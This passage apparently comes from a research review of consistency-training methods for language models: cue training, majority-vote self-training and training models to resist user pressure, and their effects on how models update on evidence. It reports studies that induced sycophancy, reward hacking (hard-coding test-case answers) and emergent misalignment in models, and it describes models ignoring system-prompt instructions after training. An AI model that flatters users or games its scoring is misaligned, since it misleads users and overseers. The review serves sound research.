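Under all four methods, a model that followed only correct cues would still incur a loss, because its behaviour would differ between prompts with and without the cue. BCT's loss is lowest when the model responds to the cued prompt exactly as it would without the cue. The losses for ACT and AttCT are lowest when the cue does not change the activations or attention patterns they compare. RMCT stops changing the model when the cue no longer affects how often it chooses the cued option. BCT trained the models to reject some correct cues, because its training targets were the models' own uncued answers. In 144 of the 239 cases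 where the cue was correct, Gemma's target was a different answer. The figure for Llama was 114.

Gupta and colleagues tried to change this by giving BCT better targets. Their first variant, Bayes-BCT, treats the cue as right with probability r. It multiplies the model's original probability for each option by r if the cue names that option, and by (1 − r)/(K − 1) if it doesn't, where K is the number of options. It then rescales the results to sum to 1 and samples a target from them.

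Suppose there are four options, r is 0.8 and the cue names B. A model that gave each option a probability of 0.25 would raise B to 0.8. A model that gave A 0.9 and divided the rest equally would raise B to only about 0.29 and would still favour A. An agent that weighs cues this way follows them mainly when it is unsure, so it is selective without needing to know which cues are correct.

In practice, neither model became selective. On Gemma, with r set to 0.8, the drop in following wrong cues shrank from 30.4 to 19.1 points and the drop in following correct cues shrank from 38.4 to 27.6, so the ratio of the correct-cue drop to the wrong-cue drop rose to 1.45. A second variant used the correct answers to keep the model's own target if it was right, replace a wrong target when the cue was right, and discard all other examples. This lowered the ratio to 1.06, still far above one half, and again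 weakened the protection against wrong cues. On Llama, neither variant clearly reduced harmful-cue following.

One possible reason is that models this small don't have probabilities reliable enough for Bayes-BCT to use. A model that must answer with a single letter also has no chance to check a suggestion before accepting it. BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason in writing, so larger models might do better with the same targets.

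### Position and the attention heads

The training worked mainly on cues placed where they had appeared during training. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT reduced harmful-cue following by less than a tenth, and BCT made Llama more susceptible. RMCT on Llama was the least affected by position. The table overstates the robustness of RMCT on Gemma, because that model had developed a tendency to answer D, which looks like resistance to cues for other letters. A stricter count that allows for this shows a reduction of only 10% at the end of the prompt.

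This matters for belief revision because a correction in conversation normally comes after the question. A model that had become insensitive to suggestions in general would also resist late ones, but most of these models still followed them. But the result depends on the training data. When the researchers spread the training cues over all four positions, as the original BCT recipe does, BCT removed 93% of Gemma's tendency to follow harmful cues at the end of the prompt and 55% of Llama's. Correct cues also lost more influence than they did with standard BCT.

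The team had earlier identified a few attention heads that carry cues to the answer. "Reader" heads take information from the cued letter, and "writer" heads pass on much of its effect. To test whether the trained models still used these heads, the researchers took the errors that cues still caused after training and replaced the heads' activations with those from the same prompt without the cue. This corrected 60–91% of the errors, compared with at most 12% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The same intervention had corrected 82% of the errors in the original Gemma and 65% in the original Llama.

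They then copied attention weights from the trained models into the original ones, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the cue-carrying heads reproduced 49–73% of the improvement, while copying the layers after those heads reproduced at most 8%. Results for BCT were similar on Gemma, but on Llama, copying the later layers reproduced a quarter of BCT's improvement. The test could not locate the effect of RMCT, which also changes other weights.

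Training therefore seems to weaken the cue's effect on the answer without removing the route by which it acts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* concluded that BCT learns a different solution from ACT and AttCT, because it shifts the activations in a different direction. The two studies measured different things, so their findings are compatible. Neither tested whether the same heads also carry evidence, so the circuit analysis can't show how training affects a model's response to a sound correction.

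### Larger models and users who are right

Small models that answer with a single letter might be a special case. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek's R1, with a target equivalent to BCT's. They wanted to stop the models from affirming claims that the models rejected when asked neutrally. In most of the training examples, a system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) told the model to agree with the user, and the user then stated a false belief. Each model learned to respond as it would to the question alone.

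On new questions, the share of cases in which the model affirmed a falsehood it otherwise rejected fell from 66.6% to 0.7% for QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% for R1. But agreement with users who suggested the correct answer also fell, from 91.5% to 76.3% for QwQ and from 88.9% to 50.0% for R1.

These last figures are close to the trained models' accuracy when the user suggested nothing, which was 74.8% for QwQ and 54.2% for R1. The models appear to have given their own answer whatever the user suggested, so they agreed with a correct user about as often as they would have been right anyway. They were trained to do this. Every user belief in the training data was false, so nothing in the data rewarded listening to a user.

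The training also made the models more likely to ignore plainly relevant information. QwQ's compliance with harmless instructions in the system prompt fell from 94.2% to 74.8%, and R1's from 82.4% to 54.8%. Each model kept at least 27 of 30 requested secrets, such as a surprise for a friend, before training but only 2 afterward. Tang and Khanna call this "context blindness". The models learned to reason as if the system prompt weren't there because the target responses were generated without it.

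Their own method, PACT, changes the training targets so that the reasoning first acknowledges the pressure and then declines to follow it. It also mixes in ordinary tasks with system prompts. PACT restored compliance with instructions and most of the secret-keeping, but agreement with correct users stayed low, at 77.0% for QwQ and 52.8% for R1, so ignoring the context can't fully explain the lower agreement.

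Most of the loss came from questions that the models could not answer on their own. On these, QwQ's agreement with correct suggestions fell from 82% to 30% after PACT, and R1's fell from 81% to 25%. Agreement with false suggestions fell from 58% to 4% for QwQ and from 45% to 2% for R1. Tang and Khanna argue that declining both kinds of suggestion is reasonable because the models can't tell them apart on such questions.

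The reported figures suggest that the models could tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones to some extent, since they accepted correct ones more often both before and after training. Some of their agreement with correct suggestions may be luck, because a model that fails a question once may get it right on another attempt. Even so, training seems mainly to have made the models less willing to accept suggestions of any kind, rather than worse at recognising good ones.

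### From hints to evidence

A cue by definition provides no valid evidence, so a model that ignores a correct one may be reasoning well. If a user picks an option at random and happens to be right, the model has no more reason to follow the suggestion than if the user had been wrong. In Gupta and colleagues' training data, the suggestions were right about 20% of the time. Random guessing on a four-option question would be right 25% of the time, so the suggestions were not useful evidence.

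Whether a hint is irrelevant depends on who gives it. The users in the training data are mostly or always wrong, but real users may be better informed. If users who say "I believe the answer is B" are right 70% of the time, their opinion is evidence, and an agent that found all four options equally likely should raise its probability for B to 0.7. A model trained to ignore such remarks would then do worse than one that weighed them.

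These studies do not show whether the trained models would ignore evidence, because none of them gave a trained model a sound argument or a reliable document in favour of the right answer. Such tests exist for the related practice of training models to keep their answers when challenged. For BCT and related methods, the closest substitute is a test in which the cue is an argument for a wrong option.

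Models trained only on suggested answers did not generally stop responding to arguments. In Chua and colleagues' tests, a bad argument made GPT-3.5 choose the wrong option 67 percentage points more often before BCT and 59 points more often afterwards, one of the smallest improvements for any cue. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, BCT made both models follow bad arguments more often (from 74% to 82% for Gemma and from 51% to 74% for Llama), which is a different failure from rigidity. The other three methods lowered both models' rates, and RMCT brought Llama's down to 21%. Every argument favoured a wrong answer, so this drop could mean that Llama had become better at spotting bad arguments or that it had stopped attending to arguments at all.

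Imran and colleagues went further and used such arguments as the training cue. A language model wrote the arguments, and the prompt presented each one as something the user had read, with a request not to be biased by it. This is a reasonable way to teach a model to resist bad arguments, but it treats arguments as something to ignore. The model was trained to behave as it would without the argument, so a good argument for the right answer would have been treated the same way. These arguments are closer to evidence than any other cue in these studies, and training on them poses the clearest risk to belief revision.

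In these studies, researchers also planted a wrong answer in an earlier turn, as if the model had given it, and tested whether the model stuck to it. GPT-3.5, Gemma and Llama did so less often after BCT, which counts against the idea that ignoring cues makes a model cling to its earlier answers. GPT OSS 20B, which was trained on arguments, stuck to the planted answer more often after training, even though it had learned to give less weight to someone else's argument for a wrong answer.

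## Training models to agree with their own samples

Cue training takes its target from the model's answer to a clean prompt. Other methods sample several answers to one question, pick the most frequent or most confident one, and train the model as if that answer were correct. They need no labelled answers, so they are attractive for problems that few people can solve. They are also the clearest reason to worry about rigidity, because they reward a model simply for agreeing with itself.

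### The majority vote as a reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the same questions they would later have to answer, without giving them the solutions. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question.
2. The most frequent final answer becomes the label.
3. Each of 32 solutions earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and reinforcement learning makes the rewarded solutions more probable.

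The accuracy of the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although it lost 1.4 points on graduate-level science questions.

*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) used votes for preference training, teaching a model to favour solutions that reach a popular answer. After two rounds on two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy was within one percentage point of what similar training achieved with the correct answers. Votes worked well because an answer's share of the vote correlated at 0.8 with accuracy. But only about a quarter of the problems in the harder set had a clear majority answer to begin with.

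A vote among a model's own answers is least reliable on the problems where the model most needs to improve. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) examined 9,218 problems on which the model Qwen3-4B was unsure. On 28% of them, no answer appeared in even half of the model's attempts. On the rest, the most common answer was wrong 31% of the time.

### What repeated votes do to a belief

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. Trainers sample three answers, take the majority, and retrain the model until its probability for A equals the chance that A wins such a vote. If p is the current probability of A, that chance is

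p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The first round raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.65, and the next four raise it to 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97.

Suppose the model reads evidence that favours B by four to one. Before training, this would have lowered its probability for A to about 0.27. After five rounds, the same evidence lowers it only to about 0.895, and the model needs three independent pieces of such evidence to bring it below 0.5. The training has had the same effect as evidence favouring A by about 23 to 1, although the model has learned nothing new about the world.

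This calculation assumes that training reaches its target exactly and that the model weighs evidence as it did before training. In practice, each round of training moves the model only part of the way toward that target. The second assumption may also fail, because a model that has become certain may still follow evidence in its prompt.

The example also shows how accuracy can improve without new knowledge. Suppose A is right for 60% of such questions. A model that samples A 60% of the time is then right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. After five rounds it is right in about 59% of cases because it nearly always answers A, but its confidence in A has risen to 97%, well above the 60% of questions for which A is right.

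Some extra confidence may be justified. If answers that win 60% of the vote are right 90% of the time, the model should be 90% confident in them. But majority training raises confidence regardless of how accurate the vote is. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that reducing the samples to one winner discards their distribution. For example, a 33–31 vote produces the same label as a unanimous one.

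He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) derived the effect in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* for a common form of reinforcement learning that penalises departures from the previous model. If each round fully optimised its reward, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Evidence multiplies odds in the same way under Bayes' theorem, so training in effect treats the model's own majority vote as evidence. They prove that the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1, provided the majority never changes and every round makes its answer more probable.

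Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculated the average push from a vote of three when the model takes small steps. On the log-odds of A, it is proportional to

p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Each round in the example also raises p by this amount, which is positive when A leads, negative when B leads, and close to 0 when the model is nearly certain. Training therefore pushes the model towards whichever answer is ahead and then leaves it there.

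Training methods that don't use majority votes can also cause such overconfidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on seven tasks with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Supervised fine-tuning kept the model's confidence in line with its accuracy, while reinforcement learning and preference training made it overconfident. Further supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning brought confidence back in line with accuracy. This is only indirect evidence about belief revision, because the study measured the model's confidence, not how much a correction would change it.

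### Wrong majorities

If the correct answer starts with a probability of 0.4 in the same example, five rounds reduce it to 0.03. Taking more samples per vote would not help, because the vote would pick the wrong answer more reliably. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this error from the chance errors of small samples. Its remedy gives less weight to labels that could easily have come out differently. This addresses chance errors, but it does not catch a model that consistently prefers a wrong answer, because that model's labels are also stable.

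In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems during majority-vote training of three models. Before training, the models could reliably solve 44.5% of the problems. They learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch, while their accuracy fell on 21.6%. Accuracy fell on far fewer problems for strong models. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it fell on 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

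Lin and colleagues say the degraded problems went from correct to incorrect, which seems too strong. Llama's overall accuracy on the 500 problems rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, but only 46.2% of the problems did not degrade. If both figures describe the end of training, the model must still have solved some of the degraded problems some of the time.

Once Llama got worse at a problem, however, it rarely recovered. Among the problems it ended up failing or solving less often, the correct answer won the vote in about 58% of the early steps but almost never in the final third of training. 41.1% of samples were correct while the winning answer still changed often, compared with 3.3% once it had stopped changing. More training of the same kind could hardly fix this, because it rewards a correct solution only when the correct answer wins the vote.

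In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round under ordinary majority training, but verification with an outside tool can replace it. The tool's evidence enters through the training label, so this result doesn't show whether the model would accept the same evidence in its prompt.

Researchers disagree to some extent about how much of the training is sharpening, which only strengthens a model's existing preferences. He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. Its top answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases. But training on one question can also affect answers to others, which the example above leaves out. When He and colleagues trained the model on six problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong, it still learned to solve two other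 problems.

Zuo and colleagues likewise found that trained models could beat the majority vote of the original model. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) gave a frozen copy of the model a solution that reached the majority answer, then trained the model to match the copy's predictions token by token. The trained model solved problems that it had failed in all 32 attempts before training, and its majority vote became more accurate. Training on self-agreement can therefore correct some errors, even though it reinforces others.

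### Collapse to a single answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran majority-vote training for longer. On two of three training sets, it matched the best results of training with correct answers. On the third, about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps and then fell, while the reward for agreement jumped. The model had begun writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem, which earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree.

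He et al. tried five rewards based on agreement or confidence, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Stopping early avoids this, but trainers need some labelled questions to know when to stop.

A collapsed model can't follow evidence in its prompt, because its answer hardly depends on the prompt. An ordinary accuracy test would reveal this extreme loss of responsiveness. The milder sharpening that comes earlier is harder to notice because accuracy is still rising.

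Ding explains why collapse depends on the number of training problems. He and colleagues had found that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently failed with 512 or more. In Ding's model, each problem has its own parameter and all problems share another, which could represent a general preference for some answer. With N problems, each one receives only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter collects the signal from all of them. More problems therefore give a shared preference more time to grow before the individual answers become fixed. Collapse begins at roughly

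N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F]),

where δ is the size of the initial random bias, λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer, F is the initial value of p(1 − p)(2p − 1), and F* is its maximum, about 0.096.

With invented values of 0.01 for δ and 0.1 for λ, a model that starts at 0.6 collapses after about 660 problems, while one that starts at 0.75 collapses after about 18,000, so less certain models are more vulnerable. In a small Transformer, the type of network used for language models, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it made the model collapse again. A version of the theory adapted to networks ranked training runs by risk but underestimated how often they would collapse.

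### Seven methods on models with known faults

Accuracy on mathematics problems says little about how a model behaves in conversation. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models that they had deliberately given faults. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods were BCT and ACT, which train a model to ignore cues. The other five use the model's own output as new training data:

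- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
- Diverse decoding generates three answers in different ways and lets a separate ranking model choose.
- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format, such as step-by-step reasoning.
- Self-refinement asks the model to improve its own draft.
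- Self-rewarding asks the model to score its answer from 0 to 5 and puts the score in front of it.

The researchers induced four faults: reward hacking, emergent misalignment, a spurious correlation and sycophancy. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, such as by hard-coding the answers to test cases. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that develops after narrow training, here on risky financial advice. The spurious correlation was rating restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned the ambiance. For sycophancy, the models saw about 20 examples in which a user correctly stated the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too.

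The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. A negative number means the fault became less common. The last row is a control in which the model trained on its single most likely answer to each prompt, with no scoring or selection.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
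| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Control | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Results varied widely between runs, so Africa and Mani also counted how often each fault decreased. Reward hacking fell in 63% of runs, emergent misalignment in 72% and the spurious correlation in 50%, but sycophancy fell in only 25%. The large effects of ACT and BCT warrant caution because models trained with them averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, a general knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, while the other five methods averaged about 52%. Part of the fall in reward hacking may reflect general damage to the models.

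### When selection amplifies a fault

Africa and Mani derived a condition under which keeping the highest-scoring of several samples can't make a fault less common. The condition is that the probability of an answer showing the fault never falls as its score rises. Choosing from more samples can't reduce the fault in that case either. If the probability never rises with the score, neither selection nor a larger number of samples can make the fault more common.

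For example, suppose each reply a model gives to a mistaken user has a 60% chance of being sycophantic. If sycophantic replies always score higher than honest ones, the best of three is honest only when all three are, which has a probability of 0.4³, or 6.4%. Sycophancy then rises to 93.6%. If honest replies always score higher, sycophancy falls to 0.6³, or 21.6%. If the score is unrelated to sycophancy, the rate stays at 60%.

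Selecting confident replies will likewise make a model more stubborn if replies that dismiss a sound correction get higher confidence scores than replies that accept it. Researchers could check this before training by sampling a model's replies to sound corrections and comparing the scores. Africa and Mani tested only the four faults above, not stubbornness.

In their experiments, the scores were only weakly related to the faults. The fault rate usually differed by less than 10 points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers. Large effects also occurred without selection. In one model, self-rewarding reduced reward hacking by 22 points with only one candidate and not at all with eight.

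Africa and Mani conclude that much of the effect comes from a distribution shift. The new training answers differ as a whole from what the model normally produces, and fine-tuning on them changes its behaviour whichever candidates the method selects. The control also reduced reward hacking, which supports this conclusion. The source of the answers mattered too, since reward hacking fell by only 2.4 points, rather than 24.9, when half of them were replaced with answers from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model.

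The sycophancy results look different. The control left sycophancy almost unchanged, while four of the five methods that generate training data increased it. Selection or refinement may be responsible, but the evidence is weak because only multi-view consistency differed significantly from the control in a direct comparison, and most of the methods also sampled their answers more randomly than the control did.

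Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes erratic faults and strengthens stable ones. When two models of different sizes produced training answers to the same prompts, the answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But the pattern may not hold for all models. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, by an average of 23 points. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed in the version trained to follow instructions.

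The sycophancy test presented wrong answers without evidence, so it measured a yielding rate. The models became more willing to accept what a user said, which is the opposite of rigidity. Training for self-agreement can therefore reinforce a habit, such as giving in, as well as a particular answer. If it reinforces stable habits, a model that already follows good evidence reliably might keep doing so. This is only an inference, because Africa and Mani did not measure the updating rate.

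### Beliefs that settle over repeated answers

A model can also learn to agree with itself without singling out one answer. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with each answer drawn from the model's current beliefs. Before each new answer, they recorded the model's probabilities for all the options. A model's own answers are not new evidence, so under the martingale property these probabilities should not drift in a predictable direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

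Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to start where they would otherwise have ended up. Their loss is

cross-entropy(later prediction, earlier prediction),

where the later prediction is a fixed target and the comparison reaches up to six answers ahead. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions match. If the later predictions give A an average probability of 0.6, the earlier prediction should also be 0.6. A majority vote would have pushed it higher, so agreement with one's own samples need not reward certainty.

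The training greatly reduced the drift in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3-7B. Before training, Llama was 78% accurate on a set of common-sense questions when asked directly. After training, it was 77–78% accurate with one or five of its own sampled answers added to the prompt. Across both models and three question sets, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in 10 of 12 such comparisons. But Kim and colleagues warn that their method stabilises beliefs "regardless of their factual correctness".

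They did not test how the trained models respond to outside evidence. The only added information was the model's own answers, which a good reasoner should largely ignore. A model could satisfy the loss by learning to ignore its own answers, or by learning to ignore anything that comes after the question, including a reliable document. The drift measure can't distinguish these cases, because a model that never revises its beliefs also shows no drift.

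## Training models to keep their answer when challenged

A model can give the same answer in every sample and still change it when a user objects. For example, it may answer correctly, then apologise and give a wrong answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" To prevent this, developers train models to give the same answer before and after a challenge. In terms of ϕ, R holds between a question and the same question followed by a challenge, and S holds when the two answers match.

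Most training that teaches models to keep their answer when challenged uses questions with known answers, whereas majority-vote training needs no labels. Researchers select conversations in which the model's first answer was right, to avoid rewarding it for defending errors. But keeping the first answer is then always the best response to a challenge, so a model can learn to do it even when its first answer was wrong.

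Some versions of this training use no labels. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, rewarded a model for answers that were more common among its samples than it had predicted in those samples. On true-or-false questions, the share of answers that changed under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Two methods that trained on correct answers did about as well. However, this reward, like a majority vote, could strengthen an error that the samples share.

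### Resist-only, accept-only and balanced training

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, compared training a model to resist wrong arguments with training it to accept right ones. They generated the training data from arguments between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

1. Both models answer a trivia question independently, then discuss it. The conversation has at most four turns.
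2. At each turn, the speaking model writes several alternative replies under different instructions. Some tell it to persuade its partner through logic, emotion or credibility, and others tell it to hold out or to agree. This produces a tree of possible conversations.
3. Each reply y gets the score s(y) = correct(y) + Σ s(y′), where correct(y) is 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the replies that directly follow y.
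4. The researchers pair alternative replies that give different answers at the same point, and prefer the one with the higher score.

In one conversation, a reply that insists on Shirley Bassey after the other speaker wrongly suggests Paul McCartney scores highly because it leads to two more correct answers.

The researchers first fine-tuned models on the preferred replies, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred reply y₁ and a rejected reply y₂, DPO minimises

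−log σ(β[r(y₁) − r(y₂)]),

where r(y) is the logarithm of how much more probable y has become since training began, β is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one.

The resist-only version used only pairs in which a correct model should keep its answer. The accept-only version used pairs in which a mistaken model should change its answer, and the balanced version used both kinds equally. The researchers trained each version three times with different random seeds.

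Llama-3.1-70B originally adopted 61% of the false answers that an adversary argued for over several rounds. The rate fell to 15% after resist-only training and 23% after balanced training, but rose to 86% after accept-only training. Results varied more across resist-only runs, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, than across balanced runs, with 4.

The challenge "I don't think so. Are you sure?" lowered the original model's accuracy from 73% to 40%. After resist-only training, the challenge lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, but accuracy before the challenge had already fallen to 44%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. In some runs, the model had learned to refuse to answer, so it had no answer to abandon when challenged. The balanced model scored 73% both before and after the challenge.

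These two tests measure only resistance. In a third test, the model held the correct answer in half of the conversations while its partner argued for a wrong one, and the roles were reversed in the other half. The table shows the percentage of conversations in each half that the model ended with the correct answer, with standard deviations across seeds for the trained models.

| Model and training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correct answer |
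|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 25.3 | 65.6 |
| Mistral-7B, accept-only | 20.9 ± 0.9 | 62.6 ± 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B, resist-only | 64.7 ± 10.2 | 22.4 ± 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B, balanced | 53.0 ± 2.0 | 59.2 ± 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 27.1 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, accept-only | 27.6 ± 5.9 | 57.4 ± 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, resist-only | 54.7 ± 7.0 | 19.4 ± 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, balanced | 61.7 ± 6.1 | 60.2 ± 0.5 |
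| Llama-3.1-70B, original | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, accept-only | 41.7 ± 10.1 | 66.2 ± 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, resist-only | 50.7 ± 16.5 | 13.7 ± 6.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, balanced | 80.4 ± 3.4 | 68.7 ± 3.5 |

Resist-only training lowered the acceptance of correct answers by 40–48 points in all three models, far more than the variation between seeds. The largest model did not even get better at keeping correct answers. If some of its runs also refused to answer here, those refusals explain part of its drop, because a refusal counts as wrong in both columns. The two smaller models did learn to resist, so refusals can't explain most of their drop.

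In one example of this rigidity, the question was who besides Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final, and the model had answered that nobody did. When its partner correctly named Martin Peters, the resist-only model replied that the goal was an own goal by the German player Helmut Haller. The balanced model accepted the correction.

Balanced training avoided most of the damage. Both Llama models improved in both columns, while Mistral accepted slightly fewer correct answers after it. The balanced 70B model was also a better partner for an untrained 8B model. In a pair of untrained models, accuracy after discussion was 8.7 points lower when the larger model answered first, because it was then also the first to receive its partner's arguments. Balanced training removed most of this difference. The resist-only model disagreed with everything and made its team perform worse.

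Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could also predict with 96% accuracy whether the balanced 8B model would change its answer, almost entirely from the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the arguments sounded made no significant difference. The model seems to have learned to switch when it assigns the other answer a higher probability. That works for trivia it has partly learned, but it may not help with a footballer's recent transfer, because a model trained before the transfer assigns the correct answer a low probability.

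This study also limited replies to 80 tokens. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the measured trade-off between resisting pressure and correcting errors depends on how much a model may write before it answers, so the losses may differ for models that reason at length.

### Pressure and evidence tested separately

Arguments between two models are only a rough substitute for evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used reference material instead in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four question sets. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, PopQA covers lesser-known people and things, EX-FEVER contains true-or-false claims, and AQuA contains multiple-choice math problems.

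Each model first answered a question on its own. If the answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" If the answer was wrong, the model received material supporting the right one, such as a Wikipedia passage or a worked solution, presented either as a reference note or as the user's own claim. The experiment measured how often models gave up right answers (the yielding rate) and how often they corrected wrong ones under each presentation (the two updating rates).

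Before training, the two Llama models abandoned more than 70% of their correct answers on average, Gemma-3-4B abandoned 50%, and Qwen3-8B abandoned 17%. The four models corrected 54–64% of their errors when they got a reference note, but only 40–56% when the same text came as the user's claim.

Ma and colleagues then trained each model with DPO in three ways: to keep correct answers under pressure, to correct wrong answers when given evidence, and to do both. Training against pressure had its worst result with Llama-3.1-8B on EX-FEVER, where yielding fell by 33 points but updating also fell, by 54 points with a reference note and 49 with a user's claim. On PopQA, the same training lowered this model's yielding by 42 points and raised its updating by 10 and 11 points, respectively.

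The EX-FEVER figure may overstate the damage. On a true-or-false question, a model that reverses its answer whenever it receives a second message would correct every error without reading the evidence. The original Llama-3.1 reversed 91% of its correct EX-FEVER answers under pressure, so some of its apparent updating may have been automatic reversal. Even training that rewarded updating lowered the rate at which three of the four models updated on EX-FEVER when given a reference note, by 10–16 points.

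AQuA is a clearer case because each problem has five options, so a model that abandons its answer still has to find the right one. After Llama-3.1 was trained to resist pressure, its updating on AQuA fell by 18 points when the worked solution came as a note and by 53 points when it came from the user. The training made the model less likely to accept evidence, especially from the user, who might also be applying pressure.

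The next table counts outcomes across the 16 combinations of model and question set. It also covers supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trained on only the preferred replies. For the two single-aim versions, a trade-off means training achieved its aim but made the other behaviour worse. For combined training, it means at least one of the three rates improved and at least one got worse.

| Training aim | DPO: achieved aim | DPO: trade-offs | SFT: achieved aim | SFT: trade-offs |
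|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep correct answers under pressure | 12 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Correct errors when given evidence | 13 | 7 | 14 | 9 |
| Both | 10 | 7 | 13 | 6 |

These counts include both small and large losses. In five of the nine trade-offs from training against pressure with DPO, at least one updating rate fell by more than 15 points. In the other four, the largest fall was between 1 and 5 points. One of these, a 3-point fall on TruthfulQA, amounts to about two answers because the test set has only 120 questions. In the three successful cases without a trade-off, yielding fell and neither updating rate got worse. Training a model to withstand pressure therefore often impairs its updating, sometimes severely, but it does not have to.

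Combined training reduced the loss of updating but did not eliminate it. Llama-3.2-3B's rate of updating in response to a reference note still fell by 24 points on EX-FEVER and 18 on AQuA, although 986 of its 1,219 training pairs rewarded updating.

The training failed differently on Qwen3. DPO meant to help it withstand pressure made it yield more on all four question sets, by 5–17 points. Ma and colleagues point out that it rarely yielded before training, so there was little to improve. On TruthfulQA and PopQA it also updated more, so the training seems to have made it more likely to change its answer for any reason. Supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred replies made it yield less on three of the four sets, which suggests that the training method was partly responsible for the failure.

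All the evidence in this study was genuine and supported the correct answer. A model that followed every reference note would have had a perfect updating rate, so the gains in updating do not show that a model had learned to judge evidence.

### Shared components inside the models

Gupta and colleagues' experiments with cues left open whether the parts of a model that carry a suggestion to the answer also carry evidence. Ma and colleagues looked into this by measuring how pressure and evidence change

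m = log [P(right answer) / P(wrong answer)].

For each neuron and attention head, they measured how much its activation changed when the second message arrived, and multiplied this by the effect on m of a small change in that activation. They averaged the products over questions and ranked the components by the size of the average.

The 50 highest-ranked neurons for yielding and the 50 for updating overlapped by 38–90%, depending on the model and question set. Two random selections would share less than 0.03%. To check that the components mattered, the researchers copied the activations of the top 5,000 components from a run with the second message into a run without it. On PopQA, this reproduced 63–85% of the message's effect on m, while copying randomly chosen components reproduced almost none.

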